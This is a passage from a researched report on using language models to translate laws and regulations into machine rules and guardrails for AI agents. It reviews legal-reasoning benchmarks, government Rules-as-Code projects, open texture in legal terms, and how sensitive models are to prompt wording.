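Automatic scoring can miss silent errors too. Lorenzo and colleagues had few tests they could run on the code for a single provision, so they measured how closely generated code resembled the published version. Their best model wrote valid code for 93% of the 89 test provisions and averaged 61 out of 100 on the main similarity measure. Without further training, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 wrote valid code for 2% of provisions when given no examples and 89% when given 16.

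Similarity to the published code was a poor guide to whether the generated code had the same meaning. The model scored 92 when it wrote that a wage applied up to and including 30 April, which means the same as the published code's "before 1 May". It scored 95 when it invented an end date for a table of housing-benefit amounts that was nine months too late. The scores that Datla and colleagues gave to extracted fields have a similar weakness. Lorenzo and colleagues don't recommend using the generated code as it stands, but think it could save time for lawyers and programmers who translate the law together.

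### Applying rules with nested exceptions

A larger set of results concerns exceptions to exceptions. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, July 2026) tested eight models on up to 225 cases, though not every model was given every test. The models read a legal text and a list of facts, then decided whether a person qualified or an insurance claim was covered, but they did not write any rules. The overseer does the same task when the machine rule is a prompt, but a model that does it well may still write faulty code.

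Of the 225 cases, 99 used real requirements for British citizenship, 68 used an invented law on spacecraft crews and 58 used invented wording for construction insurance. The spacecraft law requires 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence. People aged 60 or over are exempt, unless the mission is orbital. Anyone with at least 1,000 hours is exempt regardless of age or mission.

The leading models made no mistakes on the citizenship requirements, which have alternative routes but no deep chains of exceptions. On the harder spacecraft law, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 got seven of the 68 cases wrong in March 2026, each time rejecting someone who qualified. One was a 59-year-old with 1,000 hours, apparently rejected because the model treated the exemption for experience as if it depended on age. When the researchers ran the seven cases ten times each, all 70 answers were wrong, so taking the majority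 answer from several attempts would not have helped.

A more detailed prompt didn't help either. The researchers told the model to consider each exemption separately and warned it about chains of exceptions. It wrongly rejected four people instead of seven, but it also wrongly accepted 20, so overall accuracy fell from 90% to 65%.

In April, the researchers repeated many of the tests with the same prompts and model names, and added 16 insurance cases.

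| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Not tested | 100% | Not tested | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 99% | Not tested | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% | 88% | Not tested | 97% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | Not tested | 97% | 100% |
| GPT-5-mini | 75% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| GPT-4.1-mini | Not tested | Not tested | 79% | 88% |

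Most of Opus 4.6's errors disappeared within weeks, without any announced change to the model. Simpson and colleagues see this as a problem for regulated work, because an organisation that tested a model in March may be using one that behaves differently in April. The results also suggest that better models can largely overcome the difficulty of nested exceptions, though the cheaper GPT-4.1-mini still failed on cases with several stacked negations.

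The researchers then wrote 20 harder insurance cases. Opus 4.7 got 18 right. GPT-5.4 got 19 right at its default setting and all 20 when told to use a little reasoning. Opus 4.7, Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 at its default setting all failed the same case by approving a claim the policy didn't cover. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.7 are the newest models in any of these tests of legal rules, and later models have surpassed both.

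All three authors are affiliated with Aethis, a company that develops a rule engine, and the study presents that engine as the safer alternative. The engine scored 100% on the 225 cases, but the answer key was the rules the engine was running, so the score doesn't measure translation accuracy. An author who is not a lawyer wrote the expected answers for the insurance cases. However, the researchers published their cases and code, and withdrew an earlier finding about GPT-5.4 when they couldn't reproduce it.

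Their other experiment is more relevant to translation. Aethis's software used a language model to write rules for nine tasks from LegalBench, a public set of legal questions. Sonnet 4.6 then extracted the facts of each case, and the engine applied the rules. This combination answered 94.8% of 949 questions correctly, compared with about 91.8% when Sonnet 4.6 answered directly. The gap was much larger for the rule against hearsay evidence, which has several parts. There the combination scored 96% and Sonnet 4.6 alone scored 74%. Written rules may well help with such law. But the researchers had refined their system on other questions from the same tasks, while the models that answered directly used standard prompts. Some of the advantage may come from that extra work.

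### Answering a legal question or writing a program for it

*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) compared the two tasks more directly. Its 6,232 questions cover US federal tax, airline baggage fees, immigration appeals and state housing law. A model either answers from the text of the rules or writes a Prolog program that calculates the answer. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the 35 tax questions and 80 baggage-fee questions with the hardest calculations.

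| Model | Tax: direct answer | Tax: program | Tax: program, with examples | Baggage: direct answer | Baggage: program | Baggage: program, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 34% | 44% | 15% | 38% | 19% | 91% |
| GPT-5.1 | 16% | 44% | 33% | 28% | 40% | 52% |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 28% | 17% | 30% | 3% | 78% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 41% | 22% | 22% | 6% | 6% | 86% |

Neither method was reliably better. Writing a program raised the OpenAI models' scores on tax but lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's. Worked examples greatly improved the results on baggage fees but lowered all three OpenAI models' scores on tax. There were so few tax questions that each tax score could be off by about 15 percentage points in either direction, so the smaller differences could be due to chance.

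Many of the failed programs contained silent errors. Dou and colleagues examined questions that o3, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 got wrong on every attempt. In housing law, more than 90% of the errors came from applying the wrong rule. In tax calculations, the most common error was recording a fact wrongly, such as the taxpayer's filing status. In baggage fees, numerical mistakes caused 75% of the errors when the models had no worked examples and 100% when they had them. Better calculation would therefore fix many of the baggage programs but very few of the housing ones.

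The programs were also easier to write than a guardrail in one respect. Each had to answer a single question about known facts, so the model could ignore any exception that didn't apply. A guardrail has to be right about people and situations its translator has never seen.

A follow-up paper, *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026), let models search the law as a file instead of reading all of it in the prompt. The models answered the questions themselves and could run calculations. With the more effective of the two main tools, GPT-5.2's score on the hard tax questions rose from 30% to 60%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 36% to 54%.

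The researchers conclude that searching helps the leading commercial models but harms models with public weights. Their detailed results are more mixed. Among the public models, the largest Qwen3.5 rose from 53% to 77%, the best tax score in the study, and Kimi K2 rose from 8% to 23%. Public models also ran out of time in about a quarter of attempts with the search tool, and the researchers counted those attempts as wrong. Some of the apparent harm may therefore reflect slow responses rather than poor legal reasoning.

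The researchers turned reasoning off for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, so these scores probably understate what the models could do. Other parts of the set-up also affect scores. GPT-5.1 scored 16% in the first study and 54% in the second when it answered hard tax questions directly. These benchmarks are better evidence of the kinds of mistake models make than of the error rate an organisation should expect.

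### Why permissive errors last longer

A rule that permits too much is usually harder to notice than one that blocks too much. A nurse who is wrongly blocked from opening a record will complain, and the log will show the refusal. But when an agent discloses data it should have withheld, it completes its task, the user is satisfied, and the person whose data it disclosed may never know. A manager who reviews the blocked requests will find the mistaken refusals, but not the requests that should have been blocked.

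This difference depends on real people using the system. All three of Wiles's silent errors were on the strict side, imposing duties on the wrong people or reporting a satellite as too close. They still went unnoticed because the people in the tests, such as Alice, who was required to leave the room, were fictional and could not object.

Correcting mistakes as people report them can make the translation worse. Nearly every complaint will be about a refusal, so nearly every correction will loosen a rule. The rules could become steadily more permissive even if the original translation was too strict as often as it was too lenient.

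A policy engine that blocks anything the rules don't permit gives some protection against translation errors. If the translator misses a whole permission, the engine refuses the request and somebody complains. But the engine can't catch a condition missing from a permission. If a rule let the insurer process data before a contract without requiring the customer to have asked, the engine would allow the processing whether or not the customer had asked.

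A mistake in a machine rule also recurs in every case the rule governs. Human caseworkers make errors too, but different ones, and a second caseworker may reach the right answer. Suppose an agent handles 10,000 requests a day, and one wrong clause in its rules affects 1% of them. The agent will make 100 wrong decisions a day, or about 3,000 a month. The overall error rate is only 1%, but it is 100% for the people the clause applies to, and they will get the same answer if they try again.

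Consistency makes the mistake easier to repair once somebody finds it. A single edit to the rule corrects every later decision, and an organisation that has kept its logs can search them for the people the old rule affected.

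## What government Rules-as-Code projects found

People were coding government rules by hand long before language models could help, and the difficulties they had are a baseline for judging the models. The projects in this section mostly encode rules for public services, such as who qualifies for food aid or which rivers the law protects. None of them produced guardrails for an AI system, so they are only indirect evidence about that task.

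### Where trained coders disagreed

In late 2020, a research project with Data61, part of Australia's national science agency, tested how consistently lawyers encode the same text. Three legally trained research assistants, who already worked together, had up to seven and a half hours to encode four sections of Australia's Copyright Act. These sections let people use a work without permission for purposes such as research, parody and news reporting. The coders worked alone in Turnip, a programming language with built-in symbols for obligations, permissions and prohibitions.

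A Turnip coder first defines terms, mostly statements that can be true or false, and then combines them into rules. In the second week, the three coders met for two hours to draft a shared list of terms. They then separately encoded three other sections, on what copyright covers and what infringes it. The researchers measured how many terms and rules the coders had in common, before and after tidying up differences in naming and format.

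| | Shared terms | Shared rules |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1, as submitted | 4% | 0% |
| Week 1, after tidying | 40% | 17% |
| Week 2, as submitted | 58% | 1% |
| Week 2, after tidying | 85% | 39% |

Part of the rise in shared terms was to be expected because the coders could all refer to the same list, so the meeting may have been less effective than it seems. It increased agreement on the rules by less. Even after the tidying, coders who had agreed on their vocabulary shared fewer than four rules in ten. There were only three coders, and they encoded different sections each week, so other teams could get quite different figures.

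Many of the mismatches were harmless. "If A or B, then C" can be coded as one rule or two. One coder excluded computer programs from a rental right with a single "not", while another wrote a general rule, an exception and a line giving the exception priority.

Other mismatches changed the law's meaning. The Act lists five matters to which "regard shall be had" when deciding whether a use for research is fair, but one of the three coders recorded them without the obligation to consider them. One coder also treated "research or study" as a single term, although a court had considered the two separately.

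The team dealt with differences of style by standardising names and formats. Where one coder had split a term that another had kept whole, the team could add a rule linking the detailed terms to the general one. For differences of meaning, the team went back to the text, its context and purpose, and court decisions. The coders used an asterisk to mark questions that remained open, such as whether a news report had given "sufficient acknowledgment" of a work, for a person to decide.

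An organisation that asks a language model to translate the same regulation twice should therefore expect two different programs. The organisation would learn more by running both programs on the same cases and looking at where their decisions differ than by comparing the code line by line, which will turn up many differences that don't matter.

Software that governments already use also contains choices of this kind. Digital Government Hub's *AI-Powered Rules as Code* notes that a lawyer and a programmer recreated the government's code for French housing benefits. Denis Merigoux, Marie Alauzen and Lilya Slimani described the work in a 2023 article, whose title refers to "unnoticed programming choices". A programmer makes such a choice whenever the law leaves a gap that the code has to fill. For example, if a statute set a benefit at a third of the rent but gave no rounding rule, the programmer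 would have to choose one, and that choice would apply to every household.

### Adding a lawyer to the team

One possible remedy is to have a lawyer work with the programmer. Escher, Bilik and colleagues tested this in 2021 with 15 small teams (*Code-ifying the Law*, 2024). Nine teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with a law student. Each team had up to five hours to build a web tool that tells people which debts they would still owe after bankruptcy.

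The teams worked from a short excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code. Under it, bankruptcy doesn't cancel child support, alimony, or debts from fraud. It cancels student loans only if repaying them would cause "undue hardship".

Only two of the 15 tools, one from each type of team, correctly encoded the structure of the excerpt, which should have been the easy part. A person may have several kinds of debt, and courts agree that each kind must be considered separately. Several of the computer scientists' teams thought a student loan could cancel other debts, so their tools would have treated debts from fraud as forgiven if the debtor also had a student loan.

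The law students generally understood the excerpt, but the code left out much of what they understood. Most of the mixed teams relied on an outline or flowchart that the law student drew up for the programmer. One flowchart ended as soon as the user reported a fraud debt, so the user was never asked about child support or student loans. On another team, the law student noticed that the tool jumped to the wrong question. The programmer replied that any problem must be in the outline, and the team left the tool unchanged. In half of the mixed teams, the law student took no part in testing.

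The mixed team that succeeded worked more closely together. The law student asked how the code worked, kept returning to the statute with the programmer, and eventually wrote the instructions as pseudocode, an informal sketch of a program's logic.

"Undue hardship" was supposed to be the hard part, because US courts use two different tests for it. None of the computer scientists' teams noticed the ambiguity. Six of their nine tools asked users whether they would suffer undue hardship, two used a definition from disability law, and one ignored the exception and treated every student loan as impossible to discharge in bankruptcy.

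All six law students saw the ambiguity, but five of their teams resolved it by making the law stricter. Many replaced the courts' "minimal" standard of living with the federal poverty line, although courts have cancelled the loans of people who were not in poverty. The students wanted something a computer could check, and the stricter version had clearer boundaries. The sixth team told users to consult a lawyer.

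A language model that has to produce a testable rule may take the same shortcut. The model that translated the GDPR did something similar when it turned one factor in judging consent into an outright bar. In a guardrail, a rule stricter than the original regulation would block lawful actions, and it would also look more precise than the regulation.

Most of the computer scientists also trusted their tools too much. Fifteen of the 19 were willing to let court clerks use them to decide real cases, while none of the six law students were. Escher and colleagues caution against applying their results to well-funded teams with long schedules. The participants were students and recent graduates who finished in an afternoon, so the study resembles a hackathon more than work in a government department. It is still good evidence that including a lawyer on the team is not enough, especially if the lawyer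 leaves the testing to someone else.

### What changed when models had the policy manuals

A team at Georgetown University ran four experiments on whether language models could take over some of this work, and published the results in March 2025. The experiments covered seven US states' versions of SNAP, which helps people on low incomes buy food, and Medicaid, which pays for their health care. Most of the work used OpenAI's GPT-4o. The first experiment also used the web versions of ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, which then ran on GPT-3.5 and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Newer models have since surpassed all of these.

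In the first experiment, the researchers asked the models questions such as "Who is eligible for Medicaid in Texas?" Two reviewers, who were not experts in the states' policies, scored the answers from 1 to 5. Each model averaged a little over 4 for giving current information about the right state, but only about 3 for completeness. The models did worst on current information when the question involved a particular income. They gave much less complete answers when asked for all eligibility criteria at once than when asked about one at a time.

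For the second experiment, the researchers gave GPT-4o the states' policy manuals. The manuals were too long to fit in a prompt, so software searched them for relevant passages and added those to each question, a method called retrieval. Accuracy averaged more than 4 in every state, but completeness averaged between 1.7 and 3.2. When asked who qualifies for SNAP in Georgia, GPT-4o listed being aged 53 to 59 as a criterion, apparently because the search had found a passage about work requirements.

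The manuals caused some of the trouble. California's SNAP manual ran to 1,395 pages, and its Medicaid plan included scanned pages with revoked policies crossed out in pen. Software that extracts text from these pages could easily miss the pen marks and present revoked policies as current.

The third experiment came closest to translating policy into machine rules. The researchers first asked GPT-4o to find the rules in a manual by itself, but the results changed too much with the wording of the prompt. They then wrote a template by hand, listing the rules they expected to find, such as the income limit for each family size. GPT-4o filled in the values for SNAP in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Texas, with and without passages from the manuals.

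Without the manuals, it scored 0% on income and asset limits in all three states. It did much better on rules that vary less between states, scoring 100% on citizenship and work requirements, apart from a mistake about residency in Texas. With the manuals, it scored 100% on nearly everything. The exceptions included Pennsylvania's deductions, Texas's monthly allotment and Georgia's certification period, which is how long a household can receive benefits before renewing.

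Digital Government Hub traces the Georgia error to the researchers' document collection, which didn't include the relevant passage. GPT-4o filled in a wrong value anyway. A translator working from an incomplete set of company policies could do the same, and its invented value would look just like the correct ones around it.

The improvement from 0% to nearly 100% shows that a model's memory is a poor source for rules that vary by place or change often. It is weaker evidence about whether GPT-4o could have translated the manuals on its own, because the template listed the rules to look for. Kholkar and Ahuja's best translator, which had no such list, missed many of the marked rules. A shared template is feasible for SNAP because every state runs a version of the same federal programme. An organisation writing rules for an AI agent would first have to work out which rules to list.

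### Code that ran but decided wrongly

In the fourth experiment, GPT-4o wrote a Python program to decide whether a SNAP applicant in Georgia had to register for work. This time the researchers supplied an excerpt from the manual and checked that it contained everything the program needed, so a failed search couldn't explain the errors. They prompted the model in three ways.

Given a short prompt, GPT-4o wrote a program that ran but was unstable and put some applicants in the wrong category. The program crashed when checking whether a 16- or 17-year-old was exempt, because it relied on the applicant's school status, which it had never collected.

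A long, eight-step prompt worked best. The program was more consistent and its decisions were partly correct, but its thresholds were still written directly into the code, so somebody would have to find and edit them whenever the policy changed.

The researchers had expected a gradual approach to do better still. GPT-4o summarised the excerpt, turned the summary into pseudocode and turned the pseudocode into Python. At each step it worked from its own previous output, and the mistakes accumulated:

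- The summary said that people aged 51 to 59 had to register, but left out the exemptions for those who were medically unfit or caring for a child under six.
- The pseudocode exempted all carers, without checking whether they cared for a young child or an incapacitated person.
- The final program referred to a "head of household" value that the pseudocode had never defined, and didn't run.

The summary was too strict and the pseudocode too lenient, so the errors would not have shown up as a consistent bias. The crash at the end at least prevented anyone from using the program. Pipelines that translate regulation for AI systems also work in stages, and giving the model the original text at every stage, along with the previous stage's output, would be an easy precaution.

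These results are rough, partly because the researchers tested only one rule in one state. They also had no test cases from policy experts, so they judged the programs by reading and running them, and described the results in words such as "partially correct" instead of error rates. They concluded that models should assist rather than replace human experts and developers.

The Georgetown researchers were one of twelve teams that presented work in the 2024 *Policy2Code Prototyping Challenge*, in which the Digital Benefits Network invited people to try translating benefits policy with AI. Several teams used models to explain rules instead of writing them. PolicyEngine, which publishes open-source code for benefits rules, had planned to test whether models could speed up the coding of cash-assistance rules, but at the demonstration day it presented a tool that explains the results of benefits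 calculations in plain language. A team from Nava, a company that works on government services, found models useful for summarising and interpreting text but poorly suited to strict formulas such as benefit calculations.

Another team, from the software company Ad Hoc, proposed that policy experts describe the rules in a small specialised language and that a model then help convert those descriptions into code. The experts would remain the authority on what the rules meant. These were early prototypes, so they are better evidence of what practitioners thought was worth trying than of how well it worked.

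### Canada's comparison of a logic tool with ChatGPT

In *Rules as Code vs. ChatGPT* (2024), the Canadian government lawyers Perron and Logie compared their own code with a chatbot's answers. They encoded the Canadian Navigable Waters Act's definition of "navigable water" and two related provisions in Blawx, an open-source tool for people who don't program. The user drags blocks together on a screen, and Blawx turns them into a logic program that can show the steps behind its conclusions.

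The provisions filled about half a page, but encoding them took several rounds of revision. One of them states, "for greater certainty", that the definition does not include artificial irrigation channels or drainage ditches. Perron and Logie first coded this as a simple exception. A colleague who knew the Act pointed out that some irrigation channels are similar in size and function to ordinary navigable waters, and that the law might well cover them. Perron and Logie then narrowed the exception to channels that were not similar to those waters.

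Their final code is therefore less literal than their first version, and they think it is probably closer to the law. A model that followed the wording closely would probably have stopped at the first version, and a reviewer who compared that version with the text would have approved it.

Blawx also makes its users choose between "it is false that" and "there is no evidence that". The same distinction caused trouble with abandoned babies in the British Nationality Act program.

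Perron and Logie then asked ChatGPT whether the Ottawa River was navigable water under the Act. The smaller model, GPT-4o mini, correctly answered yes but cited a definition that isn't in the Act. It also missed the provision on irrigation channels, and made up its wording when they pointed it out. GPT-4o found the right provisions but misstated them. It treated public use as essential, although public access is only one of three alternatives, and it omitted use by Indigenous peoples exercising their constitutional rights. Giving the models a link to the Act reduced the invented wording but didn't significantly improve their legal conclusions.

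Perron and Logie's test doesn't really establish their conclusion that Rules as Code is more accurate than generative AI for this purpose. They had interpreted the law, written the rules and entered the facts, so Blawx was accurate in the sense that it followed their interpretation, while ChatGPT had to find, interpret and apply the law. In a closer comparison, a model would write the Blawx code from the text of the Act, and lawyers would review it blind alongside code written by a person.

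Two of their other results are more useful for checking a translation. Blawx can work backwards from a conclusion and list the combinations of facts that lead to it. It found twelve ways for a body of water to count as navigable and sixteen ways for it not to. Whoever wrote the code, a lawyer can read the list and notice a combination that nobody intended. ChatGPT was fairly reliable when it only had to summarise one of Blawx's explanations in plain language.

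### How newer models do on benefits questions

Newer models do much better at reading benefits rules than those in the Georgetown and Canadian tests. In *AI models are getting dramatically better at complex policy questions*, Guarino asked a range of models whether someone with $10,000 in the bank could qualify for SNAP. The answer is "maybe", because 13 states had a limit on assets, while 37 states and Washington, DC did not. Several models released in 2025 got this right, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. In the Georgetown test, GPT-4o had failed on every asset limit when it wasn't given the manuals. Guarino's test was only one question, and it was easier than filling in each state's exact limits, but the improvement is clear.

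In June 2026, a much larger test, Vals AI's *Public Benefits Bench* (2026), scored models on 230 questions about SNAP. The models answered with and without web search, and with and without the chance to ask the user follow-up questions. The table shows the percentage of marking criteria that each of four models met.

| Model | Neither | Follow-up questions | Web search | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
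| Claude Fable 5 | 63.4% | 65.2% | 67.7% | 71.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 53.1% | 58.5% | 58.9% | 62.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 36.2% | 47.6% | 50.7% | 57.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 49.7% | 53.9% | 53.9% | 57.2% |

Claude Fable 5's top score of 71.7% is the share of criteria its answers met, although Vals AI describes it as the share of questions answered correctly. Each question had about seven criteria, so a mostly correct answer that left out one detail would lose only part of its marks.

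Vals AI argues that this kind of advice needs better access to official information more than it needs better models. Some of its results support this. GLM 5.1 gained almost 22 percentage points from searching and asking questions, and all the models struggled with local procedures that agencies don't publish, such as how to reschedule a missed interview. But Claude Fable 5 scored higher without either kind of help than any other model did with both, so better models evidently matter a good deal too.

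Vals AI has since archived this version of the test because performance on it had "saturated". That usually means models score too close to the maximum for a test to distinguish them, which is hard to reconcile with a best score of 71.7% and a runner-up almost ten points behind.

The marking may partly explain the models' scores. In a trial, the LLM judge, Claude Opus 4.7, agreed with human experts on 80.6% of the criteria. Of the roughly 82 criteria that the experts had marked as met, the judge marked about 15 as not met, so an answer that fully satisfied the experts might score only about 82%. That estimate rests on a small sample, but it suggests that the leading models were closer to the practical maximum than they appeared.

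A revised version, v1.1, has replaced the archived test. On 12 October 2026, Vals AI listed Claude Opus 5 first with 76.9%, followed by Claude Fable 5.1 with 74.9%. The rise since June probably reflects some real progress, but the test also changed, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable.

Both versions test advice about one household at a time, which is easier than writing a machine rule for people the translator knows nothing about.

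### What carries over to rules for AI systems

The errors caused by weak reading or memory should matter less as models improve, so an organisation using a current model to write guardrails shouldn't expect GPT-4o's error rates. It will still have to find all the relevant documents, decide which rules to translate and choose how to handle vague standards. The human teams had these problems too, and a model that reads perfectly could still fill a gap in the documents with a guess.

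Benefits rules are in some ways easier to translate into code than AI regulation. Much of a SNAP manual consists of amounts, ages and deadlines, while much of the EU AI Act concerns how a company manages risk and keeps records. Benefits agencies can also compare new code with their existing systems, many of which have test cases. A company deploying a new kind of agent may have no earlier decisions to compare with.

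The safeguards around the code also differ. One Policy2Code team noted that the law requires a person to review every SNAP application. People can also challenge a benefits decision when they learn of it, although errors can still do great harm. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, charged people for welfare debts they didn't owe. A guardrail usually acts on an agent's request immediately, without human review. The agent may also invent the facts it supplies, as MENTOR's unguarded agents did.

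Germany may soon provide evidence from regular government work. It plans a three-year trial called "Law as Code", due to start in early 2027, and the state of Thuringia is using coded rules and AI on building permits. Permits are a useful test because building law, like AI guardrails, combines limits that software can measure, such as the distance to a neighbour's boundary, with judgments, such as whether a building suits its surroundings. The most valuable figure would be how many translation errors reach real decisions, which none of the earlier projects measured.

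## Regulation whose meaning is disputed

The teams that coded the bankruptcy rules could not have settled the meaning of "undue hardship" by reading more carefully, because courts use different tests for it. Regulations contain many terms like this, and even a perfect reader could not settle what they mean.

### Open texture

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of open texture in *The Concept of Law* (1961). His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. An ordinary car clearly falls under the ban, but a child's electric toy car is a doubtful case. Somebody has to decide whether the toy resembles a car in the ways that matter to the rule, because a dictionary won't settle it.

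Hart argued that careful drafting can't remove all such doubt. Lawmakers can't foresee every combination of facts, and they often haven't decided what they want in the cases they didn't foresee. The people who banned vehicles presumably wanted a quiet park, but they may never have weighed quiet against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. If they didn't, they had no intention on that point for a translator to find.

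*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (2026) uses the example of an ambulance in the same park. Asking a language model what "vehicle" means assumes that there is one correct answer and that a capable model can supply it. Most critics attack the second assumption, but the first matters more for translation because better models can't make it true.

Some disputes have a correct answer. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) studied missing contract terms, where the aim is to work out what the parties would have written. The study could therefore compare interpretations with the right answer, and found that interpreters could recover it from the context. A company's own policy is often like a contract because the translator's operator can ask the person who wrote it, which nobody can do with a statute that hundreds of legislators voted for.

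### Precise rules and general standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules, which specify in advance the facts that decide a case, from general standards, which leave more to the judgment of whoever applies them. *Silicon Formalism* (Posner and Saran, 2026) illustrates the difference with US law on car accidents that involve more than one state. Wyoming courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. South Dakota courts apply the law of the state with "the most significant relationship" to the events and the people. A policy engine could apply Wyoming's rule by reading one field. To apply South Dakota's standard, somebody has to weigh where the crash happened, where the people live and where their relationship is centred, and the standard doesn't specify how much each factor counts.

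Legislators often choose vague wording on purpose. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem et al., 2025) gives two reasons. Vague wording helps a bill pass, because legislators who disagree can each vote for the meaning they prefer. It also lets the law adapt to circumstances nobody predicted. Another disadvantage of a precise threshold is that people can see exactly how to stay just inside it.

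The drawback of standards is that they take a lot of work to interpret and are hard to enforce. Legal systems manage this through agencies that issue detailed regulations, courts that follow earlier decisions, and judges who can strike down laws too vague to guide anyone. He et al. point out that AI systems governed by written principles have few equivalents. If the vague wording was a compromise, a translator that picks one reading also gives one side what it failed to win in the legislature.

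### Three machine rules for "sufficiently representative"

Article 10(3) of the EU AI Act covers the data that developers use to train, validate and test high-risk AI systems, which include tools that sort job applications. The data must be relevant and "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose, and must have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will assess. The article gives no figures for these requirements.

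Suppose a company has an agent that prepares data for such a tool and starts the training runs. A policy engine allows a run only if the data pass a check. About 4% of the employer's applicants are aged 60 or over, and this is the only age group in doubt. The table shows three checks a translator could write and what each would do with two data sets of 10,000 past applications. Assume the finished tool, with either data set, misjudges 10% of all test applications and 12% of those from people aged 60 or over.

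| Machine rule | Data set A: 400 applicants aged 60 or over | Data set B: 1,200 applicants aged 60 or over |
|---|---|---|
| Each age group's share of the data is within 2 percentage points of its share of applicants | Allow | Block |
| The data include at least 1,000 applications from each age group | Block | Allow |
| The tool's error rate for each age group is within 3 percentage points of its overall rate | Allow | Allow |

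The first two rules give opposite answers on both data sets, and a lawyer could defend either rule. Matching shares is close to what statisticians usually mean by a representative sample. But the Act also aims to prevent discrimination, which supports a minimum number, because data can match the applicants exactly and still contain too few older people for the tool to learn from.

Comparing error rates addresses discrimination most directly. However, it tests the tool and not the data, and Article 15 deals with accuracy separately. The company can't run this check until it has trained the tool, so it can't use the check to decide whether to start training. The check may also need a minimum number of older applicants anyway. If the company set aside a fifth of data set A for testing, the test set would have only 80 older applicants, and the 12% error rate could be off by about 7 percentage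 points in either direction.

The rules also contain smaller choices. The figures 2, 3 and 1,000 do not come from the Act, and neither does the decision to compare age groups. The company could also have compared men with women, or older women with everyone else. The first rule uses past applicants as its benchmark, which would be a poor choice if the employer's advertisements had discouraged older people from applying.

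### A choice without a record

A translator that writes the second rule is doing something similar to a regulator setting a threshold. But a regulator often publishes a draft, invites comments and gives reasons, and a judge hears both sides and writes an opinion that the loser can appeal. The translator produces a line of code containing the number 1,000, which looks just like a number copied from the statute. The company's engineers have no reason to suspect that the translator made a choice, and an applicant who wanted to argue for another reading would have nothing to respond to.

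Running the translator again may not reveal the choice either. "When Legal Articles Resist Formalisation", another paper in the NLL2FR proceedings, by Ludi van Leeuwen, Tadeusz Zbiegień and Cor Steging, uses an example from a webinar by Poland's Government Legislation Centre. It is an invented article, based on one in the Polish Criminal Code, that punishes anyone who drives "under the influence of alcohol or intoxicating substances and poses a threat". The threat requirement could apply to both alcohol and intoxicating substances, or only to intoxicating substances, in which case a drunk driver who endangers nobody is still guilty.

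The researchers asked ChatGPT (version not reported) to formalise the article ten times. All ten formalisations required a threat from every driver, and further prompting didn't produce the other reading. Repeating the translation as a check would therefore not have revealed the problem. The ambiguity comes from grammar, not open texture, so a legislature could remove it by rewriting the sentence.

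Most of the paper describes how the researchers worked with a legal expert to turn articles of Japan's Civil Code into diagrams of conditions. Many articles caused little trouble, but they found that the right diagram for an article on free loans depended on the question. Their diagram showed when a loan agreement takes effect. It couldn't answer a Japanese bar exam question on the same article, which was whether a borrower could claim compensation after the owner had transferred the building to someone else. Similarly, a translator that has to produce an "allow or block" check has already settled which question to use the law to answer before it starts interpreting the text.

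### How rewording changes a model's answer

Most experiments on models as legal interpreters concern "ordinary meaning", or how an ordinary speaker would understand a legal term. US judges give it a lot of weight. In 2024 Kevin Newsom, a federal appeals judge, asked chatbots whether installing an in-ground trampoline was "landscaping", and later what "physically restrained" meant. He argued that models could be useful evidence because they learn from so much everyday language.

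In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues (2025) put Newsom's questions to Ministral-8B, a small model from Mistral. It answered that installing the trampoline could count as landscaping. When they added "If not, what would you call it?", it answered that such work is not typically landscaping. Another mild rewording led the model to include emotional restraint among the meanings of "physically restrained". The researchers describe the result as a proof of concept because they were looking for wordings that would change the answer, and took one answer to each from one small model.

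Waldon and colleagues also report an experiment in which Thomas Lee and Jesse Egbert asked ChatGPT the trampoline question 100 times. ChatGPT answered yes 68 times, answered 18 times that the work could be landscaping, though not in the traditional sense, and answered 14 times that it could be under certain conditions.

Jonathan Choi ran a larger test in *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), using five contract disputes and 2,000 paraphrases of each written by Claude 3.5. He found that the wording considerably affected several models' judgments. But Purushothama, Min and colleagues point out in *Prompting from the bench* (2025) that some of the paraphrases changed the wording substantially, so a different answer might occasionally have been reasonable.

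Purushothama and colleagues asked 15 models about 138 insurance scenarios, wording each question in nine ways without changing the content. For example, they swapped "yes or no" for "no or yes", or asked whether the policy did *not* cover the loss. The model gave the same judgment for all nine wordings in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and scenario.

That figure overstates how badly the models would do in most uses. One inconsistent answer in nine counts as a failure, one of the wordings is a double negative that people also find difficult, and many of the models were small, the oldest being a version of GPT-2 from 2019. GPT-4, the most advanced model in the test, gave the same judgment for at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 scenarios. Even so, an organisation usually writes one prompt for its translator, and it wouldn't know if that prompt used a wording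 that changed the answer.

The researchers also compared the models with people, using a survey with about 30 judgments per scenario. With its best wording, and a cut-off fitted to the survey data, GPT-4 matched the majority in 83% of scenarios. Always answering that the policy covered the loss would have matched the majority in 61%. In one scenario, paint leaked from a cracked bathtub and the policy covered a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". GPT-4 strongly favoured paying the claim, but only 17% of people would have paid it.

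### Disagreement over rules written for AI

In a study by He and colleagues, five models from Alibaba, Meta and Google judged whether chatbot replies complied with 56 principles adapted from the constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in 2023. For 20 of the principles, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For the principle that a reply must "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit", this happened in over 85% of them. Most regulations are more specific than that, so these rates probably overstate how often models would disagree about law.

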